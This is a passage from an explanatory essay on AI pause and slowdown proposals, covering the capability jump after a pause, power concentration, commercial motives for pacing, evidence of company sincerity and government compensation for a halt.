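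Estimates by Ho and colleagues suggest how large the jump in capability could be when training resumes after a pause. If companies stopped training new models for a year but continued their research and tripled their computing, better methods would add about 0.3 points on the researchers' capability scale, and the extra computing another 0.2. The next model would bring nearly a normal year's progress in a single step, with no intermediate models to test.

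Limiting research as well as training would reduce the jump. Lifland favours caps on the computing power companies use for AI research and development, which would slow the search for better methods too. Banning only the final training runs would save companies little money and let the overhang grow.

### Power in the hands of today's leaders

A slowdown might protect the companies that are already ahead. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomes deliberate pacing but objects to a handful of companies controlling it, and wants other countries and universities to have a say. Altman says the two worst ways AI could go are loss of control and too much power in one company or country.

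But a race could concentrate power even faster. If recursive self-improvement works well, a company with a three-month lead could use its best model to build a better one and pull further ahead each month. A waiting period would weaken that advantage by stopping the leader from immediately using its newest model for research.

Anthropic's pause in general releases has a different effect. If a company keeps training but stops selling its best models, its own staff can use capabilities that nobody else can buy. Withholding a model may be justified when releasing it would be dangerous, but it makes outside evaluators more important, because customers and independent researchers can't examine the model.

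### Whether companies want to slow down for the money

In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, published on the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) argued that pacing had more to do with business than safety. He suggested that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models might not be the best sales pitch.

Thompson makes a more careful version of the argument. He believes safety concerns motivate the call for pacing, but adds that slower progress would also solve several business problems that rapid improvement has created. He once expected AI companies to earn high profits because their models worked best inside their own software. He is now less sure, partly because Microsoft has built software that can run models from several companies. If such software spreads, AI companies will need time to develop products that customers find harder to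 leave.

Pacing could also help companies recover what they spend on each model. OpenAI would have needed about ten months of gross profit to pay for GPT-5's development, but the model was its leading product for only four months. If every company had released new models less than half as often, GPT-5 might have earned back its development cost before its successor arrived. OpenAI would have gained much less if it had been the only company to slow down, because Google's models would still have overtaken GPT-5.

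None of this shows that the safety argument is wrong, because a model is just as dangerous whether or not its maker would profit from delaying it. The same reasoning applies to opponents of a slowdown. Nvidia would sell fewer chips for training if development slowed, but Huang's claim that safety is an engineering problem should still be judged on its merits.

A real danger also does not prove that a company is sincere. Speeches are poor evidence of motive, because a cynical company can make them too. An action is better evidence if a sincere company is much more likely than a cynical one to take it. If it is three times as likely, someone who was 50% confident that the company is sincere should become 75% confident.

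Slowing down before rivals do is some evidence that a company is worried about safety rather than mainly seeking profit, because most of the commercial benefit comes from everyone slowing together. Its research budget is also evidence, since a company that mainly wanted profit would cut research and keep the savings, while one worried about safety would move the money and people to safety work. Supporting legal liability is some evidence too, because liability makes careless mistakes more expensive. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even when they have complied with safety laws, and he thinks states should be free to pass tougher laws in most areas.

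Anthropic's recent conduct does fairly well on these tests. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that the company was taking several costly steps, including moving researchers out of capabilities work. But Anthropic describes its voluntary measures as experiments, its own wait is less than a quarter of the minimum it wants the law to require, and it announced the measures less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors apparently didn't expect the measures to cost much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

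Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its stock market debut until it could make confident decisions about safety. Other funding would make that delay less costly, and Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

The companies' promises will face a harder test when one of them falls behind. If OpenAI released a much better model while Anthropic was still waiting to train its next one, Anthropic would lose customers every week that it kept its promise. Outsiders could learn a lot from whether Anthropic kept it anyway, especially if the embedded evaluators were free to publish what they saw.

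### What the profit question adds

If revenue from its existing models would cover a company's staff and computing until a pause ended, the company would lose one of its better excuses for continuing frontier training, which is that a pause would bankrupt it. Amodei's remark that businesses use only 5% to 10% of AI's available value suggests that existing models could earn more, although customers might keep most of the remaining value through lower prices.

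A halt could be profitable for AI companies and still be unwise, because it could delay cures or let another country take the lead. If the alternative were a serious risk of extinction, a halt could be right even if it bankrupted every AI company.

If a halt would ruin companies, they will lobby against it, challenge it in court and look for loopholes. Governments might then have to consider compensation. Anthropic owes about $450 billion before the end of 2030, nearly all of it for computing, and would need perhaps $40 billion to $85 billion of that to keep serving customers at its late-2026 level. If Anthropic could cancel nothing, covering the rest could cost a government close to $400 billion for that company alone. A government that didn't want to pay could let AI companies out of their contracts, but the companies' suppliers would then bear much of the loss.

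A government might find it easier to defend buying some of the unused computing capacity than paying companies to leave it idle. Researchers could use it to study alignment or run existing models on medical problems, which would recover some of the benefits lost to the delay. Inspectors would have to make sure nobody used it to train new frontier models. The government should also cover only contracts signed before it announced the scheme. Otherwise, companies could order more machines, expecting taxpayers to pay for them.

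Companies would need much less compensation for slowing frontier development than for halting it, since they would keep releasing new models and could use most of the computing power they had ordered. For the same reason, slowing would do little to make an unprofitable company profitable unless its rivals slowed too.
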